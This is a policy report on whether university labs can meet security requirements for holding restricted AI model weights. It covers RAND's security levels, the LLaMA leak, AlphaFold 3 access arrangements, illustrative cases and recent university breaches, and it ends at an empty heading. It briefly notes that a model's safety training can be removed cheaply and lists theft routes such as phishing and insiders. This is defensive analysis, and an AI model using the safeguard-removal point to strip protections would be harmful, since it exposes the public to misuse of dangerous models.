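# Whether academic labs can meet the security requirements for holding restricted AI model weights

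## What it means for a university lab to hold restricted weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without its developer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them private and offer the model only as an online service. Still others give the weights only to approved recipients, because the model's capabilities could do serious harm. In this report, "restricted weights" means weights shared in this last way, and their "steward" is the developer, model hub or agency that decides who may receive them and on what terms.

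Researchers are the usual recipients in these schemes, and many of them work at universities. A university lab that holds restricted weights keeps them on the university's machines, often on a shared cluster, a research computer where many users from different groups store files and run jobs. The steward then depends on the university's security as well as its own.

### What a copy allows

An online service keeps the model on the developer's computers. The user sends a request and gets an answer, and the developer can log the exchange, block it or close the account. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes several degrees of such access, from a chat application to a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples. Downloading the weights gives the user more access than any of these services.

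A lab can fine-tune a model through a hosted service or on its own copy of the weights. On a hosted service, the developer can detect and stop an abusive training run, but it can't observe fine-tuning on the lab's own copy. A lab with the weights can also fine-tune with any method its hardware can run, merge the model with others, or build it into a larger system.

Researchers with a copy can also study the intermediate numbers the model computes between question and answer, and change them to see what happens. Specialists call this white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) ranks it as the fullest of three levels of access that outside testers might have, above grey-box access and black-box access, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

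The same freedom lets a holder remove safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training can be removed cheaply. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Users also sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless. A lab's modified versions therefore need at least as much protection as the weights it received. Many biological models have no such training to remove. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from controls outside the model.

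Once a copy leaks, nobody can recall it. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but people who already have the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer can't patch those copies either. According to RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, a thief needs only two things besides the file: the model's architecture, which an attacker might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run it, which then cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By comparison, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the time, had reportedly cost $78 million.

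RAND's researchers relied on two facts that make weights easier to protect at a large AI company. Leading models take up terabytes, so a thief would have to move enough data to be noticed. Most uses do not require unrestricted access to the weights, so the company can put them behind an interface that answers requests but resists copying. Neither fact applies well to a university. A specialised biology model can fit in about one gigabyte, roughly a thousandth of the size RAND had in mind, and researchers who fine-tune a model or study its internal activity are the users most likely to want the file itself.

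### Proposals to give weights to verified researchers

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose an option between publishing a model and withholding it. They would leave most models open. For a model that exceeds defined safety thresholds but offers clear scientific benefit, they suggest that developers "grant downloads only to credentialed researchers". Their precedents are dbGaP, the US government's archive of genetic and health data from research studies, and UK Biobank, which holds similar data on British volunteers. They write that these repositories admit only trusted users and hold them to "appropriate security standards".

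That last phrase assumes a lot about recipients. Özcan and colleagues name no standard for weights and no one to check that a recipient meets it. They concede that licence terms offer little practical protection once weights are public, and they propose offering sandboxes, where researchers can work with a model without touching the raw weights, alongside downloads. The comparison with biomedical data is fair in that nobody can recall a leaked genome either. It is weaker on who gets hurt, because a leaked health record mainly harms the people it describes, while someone with leaked weights can use them to harm anybody.

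Toh and Jain propose a more formal scheme in which regulators, rather than developers, decide who gets access to which models. Tier 1 contains deliberately limited models for education, with open weights. Tier 2 contains more capable models for research and development, which may be released "as gated downloads or hosted access". Tier 3 contains the most capable systems, which vetted organisations use through hosted interfaces or structured access agreements. The scheme assesses each system's capability, autonomy, the consequences of its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record, then assigns it the highest tier that any of these four measures indicates. A biology model with modest general ability could therefore be placed in Tier 3 because of its field alone.

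This scheme leaves a gap in the protection of a university's copy. Toh and Jain promise "monitoring and revocation" for the gated part of Tier 2, but they explain elsewhere in the paper that a developer loses both powers over a copy once someone downloads it. Revoking a gated download can therefore only mean telling the recipient to delete the file and trusting that this happens. They admit that "Weights leak", and they set no security standard for recipients.

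Under either scheme, the question of whether a university should hold a copy arises for a middle band of models, too risky to publish but not so risky that the steward keeps every copy in-house. Biosecurity researchers disagree about how wide that band should be. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological requests a model should refuse, recommends opening some risky material to verified scientific users under institutional oversight. It also notes that neighbouring fields verify users by institutional affiliation, but that nobody has done this systematically for AI biosecurity. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) is stricter. It would keep the most hazardous pathogen data inside trusted research environments, which are controlled computing facilities where approved researchers work with sensitive data, and would bar the export of raw weights from any model trained there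 on such data. Under that rule, a university could hold those weights only by running the environment itself.

### What happened when researchers received restricted weights

OpenAI made an early attempt to restrict access to model weights in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-generating model. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* recounts that the company announced a staged release that February because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce false messages. A few outside research groups, some of them at universities, worked with the full model before OpenAI published it in November. The arrangement lasted months, so it provides little evidence about whether a lab can guard weights for years.

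Meta's LLaMA, a language model released in February 2023, is the better-known case. Meta made the weights available to approved researchers and, as Fortune (2023) reported, to government organisations. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the model for download on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Someone then proposed a change to LLaMA's own code page that would add a link to the leaked files. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in the files a unique identifier meant for tracing leaks.

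No public account appears to name the leaker or the leaker's employer, so the case shows nothing about universities in particular. It does show that an approval step and terms of use did not prevent the leak, and that a tracing code did not deter the person who posted the weights. One Stanford team acted responsibly with Alpaca, a variant it had built, by withholding the weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, as *Runaway LLaMA* noted at the time.

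That June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had put on the files, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own systems instead (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They also acknowledged that the full model allows research "not as readily achievable within closed systems". By then the leak had changed who was using the model. LLaMA caught on with developers who liked that it was free, according to Fortune (2024), and that summer Meta was debating whether to release its successor.

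RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly, citing LLaMA and a model from the French developer Mistral. Bengio and colleagues later wrote that they knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if theft means a break-in at the developer. LLaMA leaked after Meta had begun distributing copies, which a verified-access scheme also does by design.

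AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules, is an example of how universities handle such files day to day. Google DeepMind released its code and weights in November 2024 (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024). The code now has a standard open-source licence, but the weights do not. According to the project page for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, users must get the weights directly from Google, which grants access at its sole discretion and aims to reply within two or three business days.

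Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* is a mild case, because the main conditions on its weights concern commercial use and the training of rival models, and a leak would mostly hurt Google. Recipients may share the weights only within their organisation. Each file contains an identifier specific to the request, and Google may keep records of who downloaded it. On the request form, applicants give their name, country, email addresses, and the name, country and website of a non-commercial organisation. On a second page, which Boston University describes for its own users, they answer one question about whether they will give other researchers in the organisation access, for instance on a central cluster. None of these questions concerns how the applicant will protect the file.

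Computing centres have applied the same conditions differently. At Boston University, every user requests a personal copy, a single file of about one gigabyte, and stores it in a home or project directory on the cluster. The US National Institutes of Health also requires each user to bring their own copy (*Alphafold3 on Biowulf*). Arizona State University's *Alphafold 3 Usage on Sol* and Ohio Supercomputer Center's *AlphaFold 3* both announce that, because of the terms of use, staff will no longer keep the weights in a central location.

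Other centres read the conditions as allowing one shared file. Under Oregon State University's *AlphaFold 3* instructions, a user forwards Google's approval email to a staff member, who manually adds the user to a group with access to a cluster-wide copy. Under Michigan State University's *AlphaFold3* guide, users can either get a personal copy from Google or use an institutional copy after acknowledging the terms on a contact form. According to the University of York's *AlphaFold 3* guide, anyone who completes a form should automatically join the access group within 24 hours.

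Each arrangement has a security weakness. If each user keeps a personal copy, an attacker has more files to find, and each file's safety depends on how its owner sets directory permissions. With a central copy, administrators have one file to guard and one list of users to keep current, but the file's identifier points to whoever made the original request. If the file leaked, the identifier alone would not show which of the cluster's users had taken it. For AlphaFold 3 the difference hardly matters. The steward of a dangerous model would want to choose between the two arrangements, but at present the computing centre chooses.

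Google DeepMind has since loosened its approach for another biology model, AlphaGenome, which predicts how DNA sequences regulate genes. The *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) allow a recipient to pass the weights on to other non-commercial organisations, provided the terms go with them. If Google ends a recipient's rights, the recipient must delete every copy. The terms contain no clause on how to secure the weights. That may be reasonable for AlphaGenome, but a steward of restricted weights could not use these terms unchanged.

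### The decision and the order of its steps

A steward who receives a request from a university lab has to decide whether that lab may hold a copy of the weights. The head of the lab, or the university's director of research computing, has to decide what would make the lab fit to hold them and whether the work is worth it. Both decisions depend first on how much protection the model requires, because a lab may be secure enough for one model and far from secure enough for another.

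1. Decide how much protection the weights need. RAND's scale of security levels runs from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.
2. Read the university's security record, including past break-ins.
3. Check the shared cluster on which the file would sit, and who else can log in to it.
4. Find out how the lab grants and withdraws access as students and staff come and go.
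5. Write the security terms, usually in a data use agreement, a contract in which the university accepts conditions for holding someone else's sensitive files, and establish how anyone will know that the lab meets them.
6. Compare the protection that a fully compliant lab provides with the level set in the first step.
7. Choose where the weights will run. If the lab falls short, one alternative is hosted access, in which researchers work with the model on the steward's computers and never receive the file.

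## Deciding how much protection the weights need

No lab can protect model weights against every attacker, so each lab has to decide which attackers it must stop. In 2024, RAND defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker. Security specialists at AI companies now use these levels as a common vocabulary. A university can use them too, with some adjustments for the kinds of model it is likely to hold.

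### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, security staff at leading AI companies and specialists in insider threats. They sorted attackers into five classes by how many people a single operation involves, how skilled those people are, how long they work, what they can spend, and what tools or access they start with.

They then listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many are familiar, such as cracking a password or using a software flaw that the victim hasn't patched. Others involve bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's equipment, or breaking in with weapons. The researchers included most attacks because they found a case of each working against a real system. For some new or secret methods, they relied on experts who thought the attack likely or said it had happened. One entry is "Additional (less secure) copies of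 sensitive data", which includes a university's copy if the university protects the weights less well than the steward does.

Next, the experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is a rough estimate of the chance that one operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with basic security and so get closer to the weights. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are the researchers' estimates of where opinion centred, not true averages. Because each score covers a single attempt, the chance that at least one group succeeds is higher if many try.

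RAND used these scores to help assign defences to levels. If an attack scored above 1 for some class of attacker, RAND put the defence against it in the level meant to stop that class. Eight of the 38 attacks were infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a lab needs defences against those eight only if it expects a state to try to steal the weights.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect AI research secrets, reprints the definitions of the classes and levels. The table condenses those definitions.

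| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited security skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone, skilled groups pursuing a low-priority target |
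| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but legitimate access | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, one year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | State-sponsored groups, foreign intelligence agencies |
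| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

An SL4 attack is less unusual than it may sound, because the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations of that size a year. The definition of SL5 also requires less certainty than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers specified for its level, or most of them, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

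RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. A steward can therefore put more trust in the requirements for the lower levels.

For a university, the most important boundary is between SL2 and SL3. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. If a steward is mainly worried that a student or visiting researcher might copy the weights, SL2 as written does not address that risk.

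### Where the scale fits a university poorly

RAND designed its scale for large language models and similar systems, whose size makes theft easier to detect. Suppose a lab limits the data leaving its machines to one megabyte per second. A one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days to copy out, which gives the lab time to react. A one-gigabyte biology model would take about 17 minutes, and anyone who can plug in a pocket drive could carry it away without using the network. Watching for large transfers won't help much with a small model, so the lab has to control who can read the file.

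RAND also assumed that a model's owner must serve it online. A company with millions of customers can't easily disconnect its model from the internet, and RAND treats that as a serious constraint on isolating the weights. But three researchers studying a small model could run it on a machine with no network connection, so a university lab might reach a given security level with cheaper measures than a company would need.

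A steward also can't treat the levels as a certificate, because RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The lists help a security team see where its defences fall short of what experts expect. Strong defences in one area don't make up for a gap in another, so a lab could adopt nearly every measure on the SL3 list and still lose the weights through the one it skipped. Another lab might depart from the list and get the same protection in a different way. A steward that writes "SL3" into an agreement therefore still has to specify what evidence would show that the lab has reached that level.

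The scores are also two years old, and attackers now have better tools. Nevo, who led the 2024 study, expects AI models to increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). If so, the study's attacker classes will increasingly understate what attackers can do. In October 2026, a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page described how GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. An attacker with $10,000 can probably do more today than RAND's experts assumed, which is a reason to choose the higher level when a model falls between two.

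### Harm, attackers and time

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the scale as a tool for working out what an organisation would need to do to secure something against a given adversary. RAND doesn't say which model belongs at which level. The steward has to decide that from how much harm the model could do, who would want it, and how long it will be before an equivalent model is free to download.

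The harm from a stolen model depends on what it can do once the thief has removed its safeguards. Leaking a model that can walk a beginner through a virologist's work does far more damage than leaking one that saves a trained virologist a month, because almost anyone could misuse the first, but only a few thousand people could misuse the second. OpenAI's published safety policy also distinguishes models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm from models that could open new ones.

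The steward then has to ask which attackers would make the effort to steal the weights. A state with its own weapons laboratories has little use for a model that teaches beginners, while a terrorist group might want one badly. Some people leak models without intending harm, as may have happened with LLaMA. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to build the model, and a rival developer or a state might steal them for that reason. According to RAND, weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services run operations against domestic targets.

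Finally, protecting a restricted model is pointless once anyone can download an equally dangerous one. The best available evidence on how long that takes comes from comparisons of general ability. For major open models, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) records when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On the day their weights came out, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and its lag had grown to 93 days.

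Other measures give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. If developers tune open models to do well on public tests, the longer figure is closer to the truth.

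None of these indexes measures dangerous capability in particular, so the range of two to ten months may not be how long a restricted model needs protection. A developer can remove hazardous material from an open model's training data, a method that Bengio and colleagues describe as useful but hard to do without errors. The resulting model could equal a restricted one on general tests and still be much less help with a weapon. The general indexes are almost no use for judging a specialised biology model, and a steward would do better to ask researchers in the field who else is building one.

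A model may need less protection if a free equivalent is expected soon. An operation in RAND's fourth class takes around a year, so a state that expects a free equivalent in four months has little reason to start one. I think this argument is weaker for a dangerous model, because a thief could do great harm in a few months.

### What developers promise and what they achieve

Developers face the same choice for the weights they keep, and many have published policies that tie security to capability. Bengio and colleagues compared these policies as they stood in late 2025. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring for any model that could meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI required security controls for models with "High" biological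 or cyber capability, and at the next threshold, "Critical", it would halt development until its safeguards and security met a stricter standard. Google's framework referred to levels 2, 3 and 4.

Other companies planned to limit who could get their models. Meta would not release a model that reached its "High" threshold. Naver, a South Korean company, would respond to some risks by giving only authorised users access to a system, which is similar to restricting weights.

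Developers have already acted on some of these policies. In 2025, several announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they couldn't rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. When tests of a model are inconclusive, a steward can likewise protect it as if it had the capability.

It is harder to find out how secure these companies are. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their policies, and no standardised external audits. They also cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. No theft had been confirmed by December 2025, but this is weak evidence of good security because the most capable attackers often go unnoticed for years.

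In *Security*, a talk given on 30 May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. Thiergart also mentioned that some labs still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which SL2 rules out. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that works with these companies, and is therefore better placed than most to judge, but the estimate is personal and informal, and it is now a year and a half old.

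More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, and concluded that AI security is falling further behind AI adoption. They also judged that no company can handle state attackers alone. Some of the authors work for a firm that sells security assessments, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. Their list of the most important projects includes a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights. In 2024, RAND had recommended developing similar devices.

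Lawmakers have begun to turn some of these promises into duties. Nee reports in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (2026) that an Illinois law signed in July will require large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027. Those duties fall on the developers, so a developer that sends weights to a university would have to write matching duties into their agreement.

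A steward should base the required security level on the model, even if its own security falls short of that level. It may, for example, decide that a model needs SL4 while protecting its own copy at SL3. Some would call it unfair to then require SL4 of a university, but the steward has to keep a copy somewhere if the model is to exist at all, while the university's copy is an extra risk that the steward can choose not to take.

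### What the SL5 standard adds

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with the technology of the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an AI company would have to start building now to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The preliminary draft, from the SL5 Task Force, concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, so that an organisation already using the catalogue can see what more it would need.

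The draft places all work on the protected models inside a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails. Staff vetting has five tiers, and only people in the top tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, though they must still have a second person present.

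These rules would cover the work that academics most want to do with weights. Thiergart and colleagues list fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, among the activities that must happen inside a Weight Enclave. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, so a doctoral student could not rewrite and rerun an analysis script ten times in an afternoon.

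The draft leaves open whether a private organisation can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. It also reports that the commercial AI chips reviewed fall short of what SL5 needs. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated, and vendors don't claim to protect such chips against physical attack. A steward can use the draft to see how far away SL5 is, but nobody can yet buy or certify an SL5 facility.

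### Three invented cases

Suppose a specialised one-gigabyte biology model predicts how mutations change the behaviour of a family of proteins. A skilled biologist could misuse it to improve a toxin, but a beginner would not know how to use its output. Two other groups are building similar models and plan to publish them in about four months, so open models will soon match this one.

The weights could enable real harm, but only by people who already have training and a laboratory. Such people could wait four months and download an equivalent, so few would pay for a serious break-in. The likely threats are an opportunistic hacker who finds the file while looking for something else, and a lab member who passes it to a friend. SL2 protects against the hacker but not the lab member, who could copy the small file in seconds. The steward should therefore ask for SL2 plus a short list of named users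 and a machine from which they can't easily export the file.

The steward should also set a date to review the decision. If the other groups publish on time, the steward can drop the restrictions. If they decide their models are too dangerous to publish, the four-month estimate was wrong, and the model may need a higher security level. If the model could help someone design a more transmissible virus, the steward shouldn't base the security level on the short wait, because one misuse in those four months could be catastrophic.

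Anthropic applies its stronger protections when a general language model, with its safeguards removed, can guide someone without training through making a known biological weapon and correct their mistakes.

States that want such weapons can hire experts, so the model would help them little. It would help a terrorist organisation a great deal, and a criminal group might steal it to sell. An insider could also post it online, out of anger or a belief in openness, where any novice could get it. RAND places all three attackers in its third class, so the model needs SL3.

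I don't think the evidence on general benchmarks justifies settling for SL2 on the grounds that an open model might catch up within months. The open model might lack the dangerous knowledge, and even if it has it, the steward would have given novices a head start. The case for going higher is stronger. If the model is also among the best in the world at other tasks, such as writing software, states will want it for those reasons, and the steward should move it to SL4.

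When Thiergart and colleagues drafted their standard, they had in mind a model that can do most of the work of an AI research team, held by a developer months ahead of everyone else. A state would make stealing such a model a priority because it could use the model to speed up its own AI research and erase the developer's lead.

In this case, the state wants the lead itself, so the theft is just as attractive even if an open equivalent will be available soon. A few months of faster research could matter more to the state than the model does. The attacker belongs to RAND's fifth class, with up to a thousand people and a billion dollars, and the model needs SL5. Neither universities nor the developer can provide that, so no security a lab could achieve would make a second copy acceptable. If the steward believes that states would like the model but would not make it a priority, SL4 is enough.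 The steward should have good reasons for that belief, because the safety of the weights would depend on a guess about what foreign intelligence agencies want.

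## Reading a university's security record

RAND's levels specify which attackers a lab has to stop, and a university's past break-ins give a steward some evidence of whether it can stop those attackers. In October and November 2026 alone, at least six universities in the United States, Britain and Denmark dealt publicly with attacks, so a steward will rarely find a university with no record of them.

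Attackers often announce what they have stolen before the university has finished investigating, to pressure it into paying. Universities have their own reasons to say little until they are sure. A steward should therefore separate what a university has confirmed from what its attackers claim.

### Break-ins in 2025 and 2026

The ransomware group BYOD claimed three of that autumn's attacks. Ransomware groups lock or steal a victim's files, then demand payment. In *Vanderbilt cybersecurity incident impacting campus devices and systems* (Greig, 2026), the ransomware specialist Allan Liska says BYOD's first known victim appeared on 29 September.

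The most serious claims by the group BYOD concern Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. In its first public notice, *Nov. 9* (2026), the university asked everyone to shut down university devices and leave the campus Wi-Fi. According to Coker (2026), in *Vanderbilt University Takes Systems Offline After Cyber Incident*, BYOD claimed to have locked the university's databases and taken research data and more than a million Social Security numbers. It also claimed full control of the domain controller, a server that determines who can log in to which machines. The group claimed to hold backups as well, according to Arntz (2026) in *Vanderbilt restores systems after cyberattack as hackers claim data theft*.

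By 11 November Vanderbilt had confirmed none of this and was still working out what data, if any, the intruders had accessed. Motycka reported in *Ongoing Vanderbilt Hack Focused on Cloud Storage* that the intruders had got into some cloud storage, including OneDrive and Box, and put research files at risk. The claim about research data is plausible but unproven.

Michigan State University's account of its cyber incident changed as its investigation went on. On 1 October it told all students and employees to choose new passwords. A month later the ransomware gang BYOD claimed to have personal information on 1.3 million current and former students. *Michigan State cyber incident claimed by ransomware gang behind recent hospital attack* (Greig, 2026) reports that a university spokesperson then said someone had possibly stolen login details, but that there was no evidence of access to other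 university data. *MSU Says Personal Information May Have Been Exposed* (97.5 NOW FM, 2026) reports that the university announced on 17 November that the incident might also have exposed contact and demographic information.

At the University of New Mexico, the attack hit the Health Sciences Center. Paganini (2026) reported in *UNM Health Shuts Clinics and Diverts Patients During Security Incident* that surgeons cancelled operations, clinics cancelled appointments, and ambulances went elsewhere. BYOD then apologised and allegedly handed over the decryption keys for free. The university says it made no concessions.

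In four other cases, universities confirmed that intruders had reached data they held, most of it personal:

- Harvard lost alumni and donor records after a phone scam aimed at its alumni office in November 2025. Leong (2026), in *Harvard Flunks Cybersecurity As Massive Breach Exposes 851,000 Users*, gives a count of 850,537 email accounts, along with home addresses and donation histories.
- Nottingham confirmed in June 2026 that intruders had got into its student records system. It assumed they had seen contact details and ID numbers, and warned that they might have seen financial records. According to University Herald's *Personal Data of Students and Alumni of University of Nottingham Taken* (2026), the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed more than 40 gigabytes.
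- The University of Texas at Arlington confirmed a theft of personal information but declined to tell Greig (2026), in *University of Texas at Arlington warns personal information stolen during cyberattack*, what kind. Qilin, one of the most active ransomware groups, claimed the attack.
- Liverpool announced that intruders had compromised "some data held by the University", in the words of Inns (2026), in *Update on Monday, 30 November*. It had not yet established whose.

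The attackers at the University of Copenhagen broke into a test environment, where staff try out changes, but it held real names, national identity numbers and contact details for about 525,000 people, as Markovic (2026) reported in *Cyberattack on University of Copenhagen exposes data of 525,000 people*. The attack also compromised the PIN codes for about 20,000 staff and student ID cards, and the university restricted entry to some campus locations until it had issued new codes. A lab that keeps weights on an offline machine in a locked room may depend on cards like these.

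The incident closest to a research lab happened at the University of California, Berkeley, and it may not have been a break-in. Security software detected suspicious activity in the electrical engineering and computer science department, and the university took several systems offline. According to DysruptionHub's *University of California, Berkeley, takes several systems offline after suspicious activity* (2026), a login server had already been down since 18 August, and the home and project directories, where researchers keep their working files, were down by 25 August. The university has not said whether the outages were related to the suspicious activity, and it has not linked that activity to a known attacker. A steward can't count this as a theft, but it should learn the cause before sending weights to the department.

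| University | Date noticed | Way in | Disruption and recovery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 18 November 2025 | Voice phishing (a deceptive phone call) | Not reported | Leong |
| Nottingham | 9 June 2026 | Not reported | Took affected systems offline; return date not reported | University Herald |
| Berkeley (one department) | Outages from 18 August 2026 | Unknown | Wider outage continuing on 4 September | DysruptionHub |
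| Michigan State | About 1 October 2026 | Possibly stolen login details | Password reset for everyone; no outage reported | Greig |
| UT Arlington | October 2026 | Not reported | Online forms portal still offline on 13 November | Greig |
| Copenhagen | 20 October 2026 | Test environment | Shut down some administrative systems on 26 October; disruption continuing the next day | Markovic |
| New Mexico | Late October 2026 | Not reported | Clinical operations fully working by 10 November | Coker |
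| Vanderbilt | 9 November 2026 | Undisclosed | Wi-Fi and email back within two days; full recovery expected to take several weeks | Arntz |
| Liverpool | 25 November 2026 | Closed, but not named | Investigation continuing on 30 November | Inns |

### How common attacks are

These cases made the news, so they can't show how often a typical university suffers an attack. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) measures that with an annual survey. In its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 98% of 49 higher education institutions had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, compared with 43% of 2,112 businesses. With so few institutions, the margin of error can reach 11.9 percentage points, though it is smaller for a figure this close to 100%. In its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey*, the UK's Office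 for Statistics Regulation criticised how DSIT explains such uncertainty.

The gap between universities and businesses is partly due to what the survey counts. A phishing email counts as an attack even if nobody falls for it, and a university with thousands of accounts receives far more of them than a small firm. The survey also counts only attacks that an institution has noticed, so better monitoring raises the figure. Universities had more defences in place than businesses. About 45% had acted on all ten of the government's recommended security steps, compared with 3% of all businesses and 30% of large ones.

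DSIT's breakdown by type of attack is more worrying. Among universities and further education colleges that had identified a breach or attack, 14% reported ransomware, compared with 3% of businesses. Outsiders had gained access to files or networks at 17% of them, compared with 2% of businesses. Staff had gained unauthorised access at 29%, compared with 2% of businesses, and students at 23%. The survey doesn't record how serious these cases were, and a student looking at a classmate's folder could count. But RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and on these figures more universities and colleges had unauthorised access by insiders than by outsiders.

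Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Education 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 2,158 organisations in 17 countries, 95 of them in higher education. Ransomware had hit every organisation surveyed in the previous year, so the survey shows how attacks unfold but not how likely they are. In higher education, 86% of attacks began by exploiting someone's identity, for example through a malicious email or a stolen password, compared with 79% across all sectors. Of the higher education victims, 53% said they lacked the skills to detect and stop the attack in time, compared with 35% of victims overall. Recovery took one to three months for 26% of education victims, including schools, and for 14% of victims overall.

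Sophos sells security products, which gives it an interest in alarming results. Its sample also excludes organisations with more than 5,000 employees, so it leaves out many large research universities, including Vanderbilt, which has more than 6,000 staff.

### State-backed theft of research

Criminals mostly want data they can sell or use for extortion, but research attracts state attackers. *Copenhagen University Breach Compromises Data on Half a Million People* (Muncaster, 2026) describes universities as long-standing targets for states that want sensitive research and intellectual property. US prosecutors have detailed several such campaigns.

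In March 2018 the US Department of Justice announced charges against nine Iranians connected with the Mabna Institute, an Iran-based company. The department alleged that since 2013 they had broken into 144 American universities and 176 universities in 21 other countries, in many cases on behalf of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and had taken at least 31.5 terabytes of academic data and intellectual property. Much of this was journals, theses and electronic books, so the total overstates how much secret research they obtained, but it does show how much data can leave universities over several years. A one-gigabyte biology model would have been about one part in 30,000 of that total.

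The hackers allegedly studied what a professor had published, then emailed the professor, posing as an academic at another university who had read the work. A link in the email led to an imitation of the professor's university login page, which recorded the password. According to the indictment, the hackers targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts and got into about 8,000.

Later cases involve research closer to the biology that worries stewards. In July 2021 the department unsealed charges against four Chinese nationals, three of whom it identified as officers of a provincial branch of China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors alleged that the group had sought research on Ebola, MERS, HIV/AIDS, Marburg virus and tularaemia from universities and research institutes. In July 2025 the department announced the arrest in Italy of Xu Zewei, a Chinese national. It accused Xu of hacking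 American universities for COVID-19 research in 2020 on the orders of Shanghai's state security bureau.

Most of the defendants have never stood trial, but the allegations make it hard to assume that states would ignore a university's copy of a restricted biology model. The Mabna charges describe phishing, which costs almost nothing. If a university can't stop it, a state may be able to steal the weights without using its more advanced tools.

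### What the record can prove

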